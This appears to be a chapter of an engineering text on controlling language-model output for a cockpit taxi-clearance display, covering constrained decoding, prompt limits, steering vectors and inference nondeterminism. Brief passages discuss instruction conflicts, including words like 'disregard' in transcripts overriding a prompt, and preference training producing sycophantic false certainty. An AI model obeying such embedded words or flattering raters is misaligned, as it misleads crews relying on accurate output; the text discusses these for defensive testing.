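A simpler option for the taxi card's maker is to have the system treat the first time the mask blocks the model's top choice as a warning and withhold the card. *Structural Automata* points out that, when the decoder always takes the most probable token, masked and unmasked outputs are identical until that first block. In the crossing example, the system would stop at CROSS. The crew would sometimes go without a card that masking could have repaired safely, but fine-tuning should make openings like SURE rare.

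### Tests of current engines

Geng and colleagues tested six engines on schemas from real software. For each engine, they counted the schemas it accepted without an error and how many of those its output satisfied. The compliance rate is the second count divided by the first.

| Engine | Function-call schemas accepted | Compliance | Hard GitHub schemas accepted | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
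| No engine | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| Llama.cpp | 98% | 97% | 61% | 63% |
| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 86% | 100% | Under 1% | Not reported |

OpenAI and Gemini ran their own models, so their results aren't directly comparable with the others. Most of Outlines' failures were timeouts. OpenAI rejected most of the hard schemas, but its output complied with all those it accepted. For a safety function, rejecting a schema is better than enforcing only part of it, because a rejection shows up during development, while partial enforcement may not be noticed until the system is in service.

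A second test used 45 categories of JSON Schema features. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. Guidance also blocked valid outputs in seven categories, and Llama.cpp did so in 18. For the taxi card, blocking valid outputs could prevent the model from writing the correct runway.

These results come from early 2025, and the test wasn't fully independent. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and the project behind Guidance, the engine that performed best, hosts the benchmark. Newer comparisons, including the one by Collura and colleagues, often come from developers of rival methods. In *GRID* (2026), which presents a competing engine, llguidance wrongly rejected one or two of 11 database queries, depending on the tokenizer.

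Speed is less of a concern. Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token on the function-call schemas, compared with 15.4 without constraints, because it inserts forced text without running the model. Outlines took 30.3 milliseconds. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured slowdowns of 1.05 to 1.27 times with a newer version of the serving software vLLM. Complex programming languages, whose grammars are far larger than the taxi card's, can still slow an engine down. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports computing masks for such languages up to 700 times faster than existing engines.

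### Whether a fixed format makes answers worse

A mask can prevent malformed output, but it could also interfere with how the model solves the problem. Studies disagree about how much this matters and what causes it.

Geng and colleagues found small gains in accuracy from constrained decoding. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 80.1% to 83.8% with the Guidance engine, and three other engines also improved it. The required format had one field for reasoning and another for the answer.

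In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on mathematics, science and logic problems. In 144 comparisons, they found 72 statistically significant losses in accuracy and four gains. Most of the loss came from asking for the format, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Enforcing the grammar lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59.4 points on mathematics when a grammar enforced XML, another data format.

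Verma instead attributes the loss of accuracy to enforcing the grammar rather than to asking for JSON. Asking three small models for JSON had effects on their GSM8K accuracy ranging from a 5.7-point gain to a 3.4-point loss. Enforcing the grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for one model, 4.4 for another, and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 80.5% to 55.2%. Geng and colleagues measured a gain with Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of problem, so the prompt, schema or engine version probably matters more than whether a mask is used.

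Measurement errors can also make a format look harmful. In an early run, Verma recorded 27.2% accuracy for a model that normally scored about 92%, because a length limit had cut off its working. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that format demands reduce performance more in weaker models, and cites a causal analysis that found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

All these tests involve reasoning, but the taxi card's model mostly copies values from a transcript. It has fewer intermediate steps for a format to disrupt, so a 25-point loss seems unlikely. The published results can't rule one out for a particular model and grammar, however, so the maker should run the same clearances with the mask on and off and compare the slot values.

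### What a correct grammar guarantees

If the grammar describes exactly the intended outputs, the engine applies it correctly, and generation reaches the end marker, the output is certain to be one that the grammar permits. This holds for any weights and any transcript. Few other claims about a language model are this strong, and this one doesn't depend on a test sample.

Restricting what the model can write does not ensure that the output is true. A general aviation grammar might accept any runway number from 01 to 36 with an optional letter. It would then accept both "Hold short runway 20C" and "hold short runway 02C", which name different runways. The taxi card's shorter list excludes both, but it still has to contain 27L and 27R, so the model could still write one when the other is correct.

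This limit is logical, so a better engine can't remove it. A fixed grammar permits the same outputs for every clearance. To allow every correct card, it must permit both 27L and 27R, because the controller may name either. It therefore can't stop the model from writing 27R when the controller said 27L.

The maker could build a new grammar for each transmission that permits only the runways in the transcript. If the transcript mentioned only 27L, the grammar would exclude 27R. This wouldn't help if the controller said "cross two seven right, hold short of two seven left", or if the recogniser had transcribed the wrong letter. *AGDecode* (2026) describes methods that enforce such conditions on meaning, and notes that they are far more complex and slower than enforcing syntax.

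Verma measured form and content separately on function calls, in which a model names a software function and supplies its inputs. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already wrote only valid calls, and enforcing the schema left their shares of correct calls unchanged, at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3 8B, enforcement raised valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but correct ones only from 52.0% to 57.5%. When no function suited the request, Mistral correctly made no call in only 46% of cases. A taxi-card model with the same weakness would often produce a card when it should refuse.

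*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores values separately from schema compliance for this reason. The taxi card's requirements need the same separation:

| Requirement | What the grammar guarantees | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| R1, content | Every slot holds a permitted value | Whether it matches the transcript |
| R3 and R4, refusals | The card contains only permitted actions | Whether the system refuses when it should |
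| R5, timing | The output has a maximum length | How long it takes to appear |
| R6, wording | Every word is on the approved list | Whether the controller said EXPEDITE, if the list includes it |
| R7, tone | Every remark comes from the reviewed list | Whether the remark suits this clearance |

### Assuring the engine

The guarantee depends on the engine, but engineers can assure the engine as conventional software. A requirement might read, "The engine shall give zero probability to every token that cannot continue a permitted output." Programmers can implement and verify this requirement under DO-178C. Because the taxi card relies on the engine to exclude forbidden actions, the engine should have the same assurance level as the function, at least level C.

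Popularity is weak evidence of correctness. *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines* (2026) reviewed bug reports for 11 engines that do a closely related job, matching text to patterns. Semantic bugs, which concern what a pattern means, made up 35.3% of the total. Users reported 82.1% of all the bugs, while fuzzing, which feeds software large numbers of generated inputs, found 6.3%. Manufacturers of safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, need to find such bugs before their customers use the system.

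General-purpose engines are hard to test completely because most schemas permit an unlimited number of outputs. The taxi card's grammar is small enough to avoid this problem. It has about 60 parser positions when compiled character by character. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that makes six million position-token pairs. The maker can compute a table on the ground that gives the next position for each permitted pair and marks the others as forbidden. At one byte per entry, the table takes about 6 MB.

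A separately written program can then check every entry by spelling out the token and following the grammar. This would find forbidden tokens that the table allows and valid tokens that it blocks. The program should also confirm that every position can still lead to a complete card. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) uses a similar design to verify the output of online models, with at most 128 positions and a check on every token. If the separate program checks the whole table, the tool that generated the table doesn't need qualification under DO-330, but the checking program does, usually at TQL-5.

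The code in the aircraft then only has to look up a row, apply the mask and pick a token. It must apply the mask after any other adjustment to the probabilities, because a later step could bring a forbidden token back. If no permitted token has a usable probability, it must withhold the card. It must also confirm that the table and the model use the same vocabulary. If token 4,012 meant L in one version and R in another, a table that was correct for the first would apply the restrictions for L to R in the second.

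## Shaping tone and behaviour with prompts, training and steering

A grammar limits which tokens the model may write, but the model's probabilities still determine which of those it writes. A developer can shift those probabilities with a system prompt, worked examples, fine-tuning, preference training or a steering vector. A steering vector is a direction added to the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

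None of these controls removes a token from the possible outputs. In the earlier runway example, L scored 4 and R scored 2, and R had a probability of 11.7%. Doubling L's score to 8 would cut this to 0.25%. At a sampling temperature of 1, about one card in 400 would still show the wrong runway, while the allowance for a major failure condition is one in 400,000.

| Control | What it changes | Main cost | Typical failure |
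|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Text in the context | A longer input every time | The model ignores some instructions, especially if there are many or they conflict |
| Worked examples | Text in the context | A longer input every time | The output copies the form of the examples but has the wrong content |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Labelled examples and a full repeat of the tests | Behaviour changes outside the intended area |
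| Preference training | Weights | People's ratings and a full repeat of the tests | The model produces what raters like, even where it is wrong |
| Steering vector | Activations | Access to the model's internals, and tests at every strength | Some outputs move the wrong way, or quality falls |

### How many instructions a prompt can hold

Developers usually try the system prompt first because they can rewrite it in minutes. When they find a bad output, they tend to add another instruction, and each addition makes the model less likely to follow them all.

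*Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored 5,993 reports that 24 model configurations had written under instructions to include between 10 and 500 keywords. With 10 instructions, every configuration followed at least 92% of them. With 500, the best followed 69% and the worst 7%. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), compliance in the strongest models holds steady up to a certain number of instructions and then falls sharply.

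*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that performance dropped distinctly in nearly all models when prompts had more than 15 instructions. The taxi card's prompt could easily pass that number if it covered all eight requirements, since R6 alone contains six rules. If a model follows each of 15 instructions 98% of the time and its lapses are independent, about 26% of its outputs will break at least one instruction.

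Longer prompts also contain more contradictions. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that tension between instructions was an important cause of the decline. Its method of improving the output after generation raised compliance by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten. Repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often brings compliance back to 90–100% (*Instruction Capacity*, 2026). That is a large improvement for a chatbot, but even 99% compliance would be far too low for a critical slot. The maker should take a rule out of the prompt wherever a grammar or ordinary code can enforce it.

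### When instructions conflict

The context often mixes the developer's instructions with a user's messages and the output of other programs. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) uses the term "instruction hierarchy" for the question of which instruction prevails when instructions conflict. Some suppliers train their models to apply a fixed order of priority. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, should give the system prompt the highest priority and the output of software tools the lowest.

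Training does not make models reliably prioritise system prompts over user instructions. *Control Illusion* (2025) found inconsistent results even for simple formatting conflicts, such as one instruction to answer only in English and another to answer only in French. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts of this kind. Some tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and for others the source of the instruction made no difference.

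No user types requests to the taxi card, but its model receives a transcript from another program, and most of that transcript is commands. When a controller says "disregard", the word cancels an earlier transmission to the crew, and the model must not treat it as a reason to disregard its own prompt. Good results on conflicts between system and user would be weak evidence that the model can make this distinction, because *Position, Role or Label?* cites a test of 37 model variants in which such results did not predict how well a model handled conflicting text from tools. The maker should therefore test transcripts that contain words such as "disregard", "cancel" and "ignore".

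### Prompts and examples in an air traffic control experiment

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested stricter prompts on a task related to the taxi card task. Nine models played the controller for a light aircraft on a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. The pilot's 36 transmissions came from a recording of a real flight and stayed the same in every run.

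The researchers wrote five system prompts. P1 assigned the model the role of controller in a few lines. P2 described the airport and surrounding airspace, and P3 set priorities such as safety and separation. A pilot then reviewed the models' mistakes, and the researchers used them to write the strict rules of P4, which included a list of permitted frequencies. P5 went further and prescribed replies to particular pilot calls. All five prompts ended with the same short guide to radio phrasing.

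Each prompt was tested with and without a worked example, which was the full transcript of a different flight. The dialogue history in the model's context contained its own earlier replies in half the runs and the real controller's replies in the other half. Three runs of every combination produced 540 conversations and 19,440 turns.

To score the replies, the researchers mainly used ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much wording two texts share in the same order. These are the average scores with the worked example included:

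| Prompt | Model's own history | True history |
|---|---|---|
| P1, role only | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| P2, local environment | 0.243 | 0.230 |
| P3, priorities | 0.243 | 0.224 |
| P4, strict rules | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| P5, prescribed replies | 0.159 | 0.224 |

The models scored 35% lower under P5 than under P1 when the context contained their own earlier replies. They began to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance, and each bare "Roger" in the context made another more likely. Using the true history instead stopped this repetition and raised the score to 0.224.

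P5's wording probably contributed to the collapse. It prescribes "Roger" for 15 kinds of pilot call, including "looking for traffic", though the real controller once answered that call with a new altitude limit. Two of its rules also conflict when the pilot responds to a request to "ident" (press a button that highlights the aircraft on radar), since one requires "Roger" and the other requires a clearance into controlled airspace.

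Strict rules did no harm when the history was correct and the prompt had no worked example. In that condition, P4 and P5 scored 0.220 and 0.218, slightly above the three lighter prompts. The experiment is therefore better evidence against letting a model's errors build up in its context than against strict rules in general.

For the taxi card, the system can avoid this problem by giving the model only the current transmission, so that an error on one card can't affect the next. But an amendment such as "make that Charlie instead of Bravo" makes no sense without the earlier clearance, so the system would have to withhold the card.

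The worked example raised ROUGE-L for eight of the nine models, by 0.016 on average. It had no detectable effect on the overall rating from GPT-5.5, a separate language model that graded some of the replies. Examples taught the models to sound like a controller but didn't help them choose the right instruction. Examples can also encourage models to invent facts. When the true history included real wind and pressure readings, models were more likely to volunteer made-up readings, and their score from GPT-5.5 for avoiding invented facts fell from 2.9 to 2.4 out of 5.

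A similarity score can also be high when the most important word is wrong. "Hold short of runway two seven right" would score 0.86 against the correct "hold short of runway two seven left", because six of its seven words match in order.

GPT-5.5's ratings showed the gap between form and content more clearly. On average, it gave about 4.1 out of 5 for callsign handling and conciseness, but only about 2.1 for operational correctness. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 2.86 for correctness. When one model told an airborne pilot to taxi, GPT-5.5 gave it 5 for the callsign and 1 for correctness.

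The low scores don't predict how the taxi card would perform. The models in the experiment had to decide what a controller should say without live traffic or weather data, whereas the card's model only has to extract what a controller has said. The experiment also covers only one flight, with a pilot who never questions a wrong instruction. For each combination of model, prompt, example and history, GPT-5.5 rated only the 25 replies most similar to the real ones, so the average reply was probably worse.

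One human expert re-scored 180 replies and could see GPT-5.5's ratings, which may have inflated their agreement. The expert was more lenient, by 0.79 points overall and by 0.17 to 1.06 points on the individual criteria. Correctness rose to 3.79 on this sample but was still the lowest of the six specific criteria.

### How tone drifts over a long conversation

A prompt that sets the right tone at the start may have less effect later. *SEQUOR* (2026) gave models constraints from real conversations and checked compliance over 50 turns. Accuracy declined even with only one constraint. When constraints were added or replaced during the conversation, accuracy fell by 27% on average between the first turn and the last.

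*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu et al., 2026) tested whether models' behaviour drifts during long programming sessions. The researchers copied a session's context at 12 points and asked each model unrelated questions, such as which programming language it preferred, only in the copies so that the session itself wasn't affected. For comparison, they repeated the test after an equal length of meaningless filler text. In 17 of 23 models, the usual assistant manner weakened by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3, often by the first measurement. Some Anthropic models also wrote longer answers and more often broke an instruction to output a single command with no introduction.

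*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found less drift in programming. The study tracked three models' activations in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their default manner when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI's own nature. The latest user message predicted a model's manner much better than it predicted how that manner had changed since the previous reply. These results are compatible with those of Ding and colleagues, who used real sessions with up to thousands of steps and asked personal questions that an ordinary coding request would not raise. Developers need to test for drift in the kinds of conversation their product will have, at the length it will allow.

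Reminding a model of its assigned persona reduces drift to some extent. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which four models played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Four language-model judges rated the student's behaviour every four turns. Repeating the full persona description reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. In the most effective condition, a separate model compared recent behaviour with the target and wrote a specific correction, which cut drift by 87%. Sending reminders only after signs of drift worked no better than sending them on a fixed schedule.

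None of the methods eliminated drift, and the best one adds another language model that the developer would have to assure. A maintenance assistant that discusses a fault for an hour might need one of these methods or a limit on conversation length. The taxi card needs neither if every transmission starts with a fresh context.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

Fine-tuning builds the behaviour into the weights, so the prompt can be shorter. The training examples for the taxi card should include transcripts that call for a refusal. For a troubleshooting assistant, the examples would also have to show the right tone, such as a calm reply to a mechanic who is in a hurry.

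Training can greatly change a model's manner. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning on examples of particular traits raised their expression from 4–34% of the scale to 89–100%. Because training can have such a large effect, carelessly chosen data is dangerous. If most of the clearances in a training set came from a busy airport where controllers often say "expedite", the model might add urgency that the transcript doesn't support.

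Preference training is useful when people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write a rule for it. Raters compare two outputs, and a common method trains a separate model to give each output a score r that matches their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If output A scores 2 points higher than output B, raters should prefer A about 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model to make higher-scoring outputs more likely.

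Suppose one remark reads HOLD SHORT 27L and another reads RUNWAY 27L CONFIRMED. Raters might prefer the second because it sounds reassuring, and training on their ratings would then encourage false certainty. Leins and colleagues cite research that links this kind of training to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user. The maker can reduce the risk by having controllers and pilots rate the outputs and by checking every output's facts before anyone compares its tone.

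Training can also target drift directly. Leins and colleagues cite an experiment that rewarded models for staying in character over several turns and reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. However, Lu and colleagues conclude that current training only "loosely tethers" models to their default manner, so developers still have to test how far a conversation can move a model from that default.

### Steering vectors

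Steering leaves the prompt and the weights alone and changes the activations while the model is running. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, each of which passes on 4,096 numbers for every token. At a chosen layer, the software adds a fixed list of numbers:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction, and α is a coefficient that sets the strength. To find a direction for formality, an engineer collects N questions, each with a formal and a casual answer. The engineer runs both answers through the model, subtracts the casual activation from the formal one, and averages the differences:

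v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

If activations had only two numbers, with the formal answers averaging (3, 1) and the casual ones (1, 2), v would be (2, −1). A positive α should make the output more formal and a negative one more casual. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which apply the same calculation to personality traits. Software can generate the contrasting examples from a written description of the trait.

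Adding a steering vector takes almost no computing time. Choosing the layer and coefficient, and testing what else they change, takes more work. Customers of an online model usually can't steer it this way because they have no access to its activations.

A steering vector that works on average may fail on many individual inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering raised the average score for the target behaviour but shifted 29–43% of samples the opposite way. A setting meant to make remarks calmer could therefore make a third of them more urgent. Rewriting the prompts used to build the vector may not help much. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors built from seven types of prompt could differ substantially in direction, yet their effects were highly correlated.

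Steering also affects some traits more than others. In *PERSONA* (2026), traits generally became stronger as the steering coefficient increased, but traits such as dependability were already near their maximum, and self-interest barely increased even at high coefficients. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found similar resistance and argues that a map describes steering better than a slider. Strong steering can also make the text less coherent. *Safety Side Effects* reports that steering against one model's tendency to invent facts lowered its coherence score to 40%, although the other models stayed above 89%.

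Lu and colleagues tried a gentler method, called activation capping, which acts only when the model's manner moves outside its normal range:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activation h points in the assistant direction v, and τ is the lowest value allowed. For example, if v has length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ = 1 and τ = 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 3. If ⟨h, v⟩ is already above 3, nothing changes. With the best settings, two models kept roughly their original scores on four tests of general ability. The method had to act on 8 of one model's 64 layers and 16 of the other's 80.

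Steering can also affect how a model resolves conflicting instructions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%, though only on four conflicts. This may help researchers understand the model, but a control that fails almost half the time gives a safety case little support. The taxi card does not need steering because its remarks come from a reviewed list.

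### Testing a setting as a control

The taxi card's switch between brief and full text can run entirely in ordinary code, which engineers can check exhaustively.

Suppose a troubleshooting assistant has a steering coefficient that makes its free-text answers more or less formal. The developer should run the same questions at every setting and plot the measured formality against the coefficient to see whether formality rises steadily, levels off or reverses. The developer should also plot individual questions, because an average can hide those for which formality moves the wrong way.

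Two control experiments test whether a steering vector's specific direction causes the effect. One replaces the vector with a random one of the same size, and the other shuffles the labels on the example answers before calculating the vector. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), both controls had effects near zero, while the real vectors had 3–10 times as much effect.

Measuring the side effects of steering takes more work. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested nine steering coefficients from −2 to 2 on four models and seven behaviours. For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the coefficient with the largest intended effect that kept the loss of accuracy within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To allow for sampling error, the lower end of the confidence interval had to stay within the limit on each of three general benchmarks. Raj then tested the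 chosen coefficient on new data, and it passed only if it still had its intended effect and stayed within the limit.

| Permitted loss of accuracy | Settings that passed on new data |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 76.8% |

The intended effects carried over well to the new data, so most failures came from the limits on accuracy. Some failures at the one-percentage-point limit may be due to sampling error. If 45 of 1,500 answers change, with about as many getting better as worse, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends most of a percentage point below zero. A developer who wants a tight limit therefore needs a large test.

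Settings that met the limit sometimes reduced abilities that the benchmarks didn't cover, and the effects carried over unevenly to free text. For the troubleshooting assistant, general knowledge questions would be a poor check on side effects. The developer should compare the part numbers, torque values and order of steps at each setting, since a change of tone must not alter any of them.

### Estimating which outputs a setting can reach

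A plot covers only the settings and questions tested. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from Apple, examines whether a control can produce the desired range of outputs at all. It treats a conversation as a control system in which the user's inputs change the model's output over several turns.

From a given opening, the reachable set contains every output value that some sequence of inputs can produce. The controllable set contains the values that inputs can produce from all openings, or in practice from a large share of them. To estimate these sets, the researchers divide a measure such as formality into N bands, try m random inputs from each of k random openings, and keep the bands reached from every opening. Two formulas give the number of trials:

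m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

k ≥ ln(εd) / ln(1 − s)

The method may overlook bands that fewer than a fraction p of inputs reach. The chance of missing any other band from one opening is at most δ. The parameter s is the share of openings from which a band may be out of reach. The parameter ε limits the error in the estimated controllable set, and d is the accepted chance that the sampled openings lead to a larger error.

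For ten bands of formality, a developer might set p at 1%, s at 10%, ε at 5%, d at 2.5% and δ at 0.04%. The formulas then require 64 openings with 1,008 trials each, or 64,512 conversations, and the overall confidence is 95%. The guarantee does not depend on how the model works, so a developer can use it for a purchased model.

In the main language experiment, the researchers asked three small models for a story at a formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, they told the model its score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. With no examples in the first request, none of the models could reach the full range of formality within five turns from at least 90% of openings. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B couldn't. The models often overshot the target even though the feedback gave them both the target and their score.

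Results depended heavily on the task. Gemma3-4B responded almost perfectly to requests for an odd or even number or for text of a certain length, but poorly to requests for a level of formality. Larger models generally did better, but a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with one turn and no examples still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random formality scores.

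A model can be able to produce every output value and still produce the wrong one for a given request. If the taxi card's switch were wired backwards, so that "brief" produced full text and vice versa, both outputs would still be reachable from every clearance. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure how closely the output matches the request. Qwen3-4B was the best of the three small models on this measure, with a median error of 0.09.

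The guarantee covers only the inputs, openings and scoring method that the developer chose. Trials that use only polite, complete questions don't show how the model will respond to a mechanic who types in fragments. Similarly, a formality score would probably be the same for HOLD SHORT 27L and HOLD SHORT 27R, so a test based on it could show full control of tone even if the setting also changed the runway in the instruction.

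## Making outputs repeatable and keeping the model unchanged

Test results for a prompt, a fine-tuned model or a steering setting apply in service only if the system still behaves as it did in the tests. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, the same model can give different text for the same input, because rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations, which can vary.

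### From a rounding error to a different sentence

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The result of a longer sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In the usual computer notation, where 1e20 means 10²⁰:

```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20  =  0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)  =  0.1
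```

In the first line, 0.1 is lost because it is too small to change 1e20. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A language model adds up thousands of products to compute its scores, usually on a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU that repeats exactly the same calculation normally gets the same result. But a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the batch size changes the arithmetic. With a small batch, the GPU may split a sum between two processing units and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With a larger batch, a single unit may compute ((a + b) + c) + d. The scores can then differ in their last digits.

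This usually has no visible effect, but it matters when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "have" was slightly more probable than "know" in one run (46.65% to 46.64%), while "know" led in another (49.75% to 43.91%). After that token, the two runs had different contexts and produced different answers.

If rounding moves each score by at most ε, the top token can change only when its lead is no more than 2ε. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured a largest shift of 0.91 for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests, but does not guarantee, that a lead above 1.82 is safe, such as L's lead of 2 over R in the earlier runway example, because a larger shift could still occur. When they rechecked every token with a lead below 2, 1.7% of outputs still differed from the reference. They had to recheck every token with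 a lead below 4 to remove all the differences.

### How much outputs vary, and what it costs to stop them

Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

Chu and colleagues found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens in five models. At a rate of 0.48% per token, a 20-token output would have about a 9% chance of at least one change. The taxi card should change less often, because copying a runway from a clear transcript produces fewer near-ties between tokens than solving a mathematics problem. A garbled transcript could still produce a near-tie between L and R.

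Hardware also affects outputs. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one model that writes long intermediate working had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. For the two models that answer more directly, the standard deviation was just under 2 points. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed the variation on those problems.

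Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 short outputs took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang, a program for serving language models, adopted the approach the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM also offers it, but vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta and lists the hardware and models it supports.

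*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath et al., 2026) measured the overhead of repeatability in SGLang and proposed an alternative that recomputes tokens in a fixed way and corrects any mismatch. Later researchers have tried to reduce this overhead further.

| Remedy | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang | 24–36% less throughput on large jobs; 56% less when one of 11 requests needed repeatable output (Gond and colleagues) |
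| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | 88.4 ms instead of 19.4 ms to produce one token for each of 32 requests; up to 74% less throughput (Zhao and colleagues) |
| CoRun, which pads every batch to the same size while generating | 32.6 ms for the same step (Zhao and colleagues) |
| LLM-42, which rechecks every token | 65% more time for Llama 3.1 8B (Chu and colleagues) |
| MarginGate, which rechecks only near-ties | 29% more time for Llama 3.1 8B (Chu and colleagues) |

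Most of these figures come from developers of competing remedies and are for busy servers. Running the taxi card on its own computer, one transmission at a time, can avoid most of the overhead. Gond and colleagues note that turning off dynamic batching makes a model's output repeatable, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise treats batch size as the source of variation on a single GPU.

The maker still needs two precautions. Serving software often saves its calculations for a fixed prompt and reuses them, which can change the order in which numbers are added, so the card's software must either always reuse them or never do so. The testers must also run the test clearances one at a time on the cockpit computer. Running them in large batches in a data centre would be faster, but it would test a slightly different system.

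### Repeatable does not mean reliable

Developers sometimes offer repeatability as evidence of reliability, but it is only one of four properties that the taxi card needs.

| Property | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Identical output for identical input | The same transcript gives 27L on one run and 27R on the next |
| Similar output for similar input | An extra comma in the transcript changes 27L to 27R |
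| Stable behaviour over time | A card that was right in March is wrong after a software update in June |
| Correctness | "Two seven left" gives 27R on every run, in every wording and after every update |

A model that ignored the transcript and always wrote HOLD SHORT 27R would have the first three properties. Repeatability is still useful because investigators can reproduce a wrong card and engineers can tell whether a change to the system caused a new result.

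### Small changes to the input

A model that gives the same answer each time to the same prompt can still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased factual and mathematical questions, with no randomness in decoding. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 percentage points. But in the worst cases, about 23% of questions were graded differently once paraphrased, and 47% of the sets of paraphrases received conflicting answers. Human reviewers judged that 92–98% of the paraphrases they checked kept the original meaning, so changes in meaning may explain a few of these cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

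Even smaller edits can change a model's answers. Tran's *perturber* (2026) shows selected cases in which a doubled space, a typo or a swap between easily confused words turned a right answer wrong. The word swaps changed around 50 of each model's answers but barely changed its total score. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the character that separates worked examples in a prompt moved scores on a general knowledge test by up to 23% in either direction, and that larger models were no less sensitive. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing lowered two small models' scores on science questions by 6–10 percentage points.

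Unlike some other studies, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) detected no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased prompts. However, it compared overall rates, which can stay the same while individual answers change in opposite directions.

The taxi card's maker can remove some of this variation before it reaches the model. Ordinary code can delete punctuation, collapse repeated spaces and put the transcript in one case, so that an extra comma makes no difference. It can't remove variation in wording or callsigns. If the callsign changes from Norfield 412 to Norfield 421, the callsign slot must change while the runway stays the same, so the maker should test the same clearances with many callsigns.

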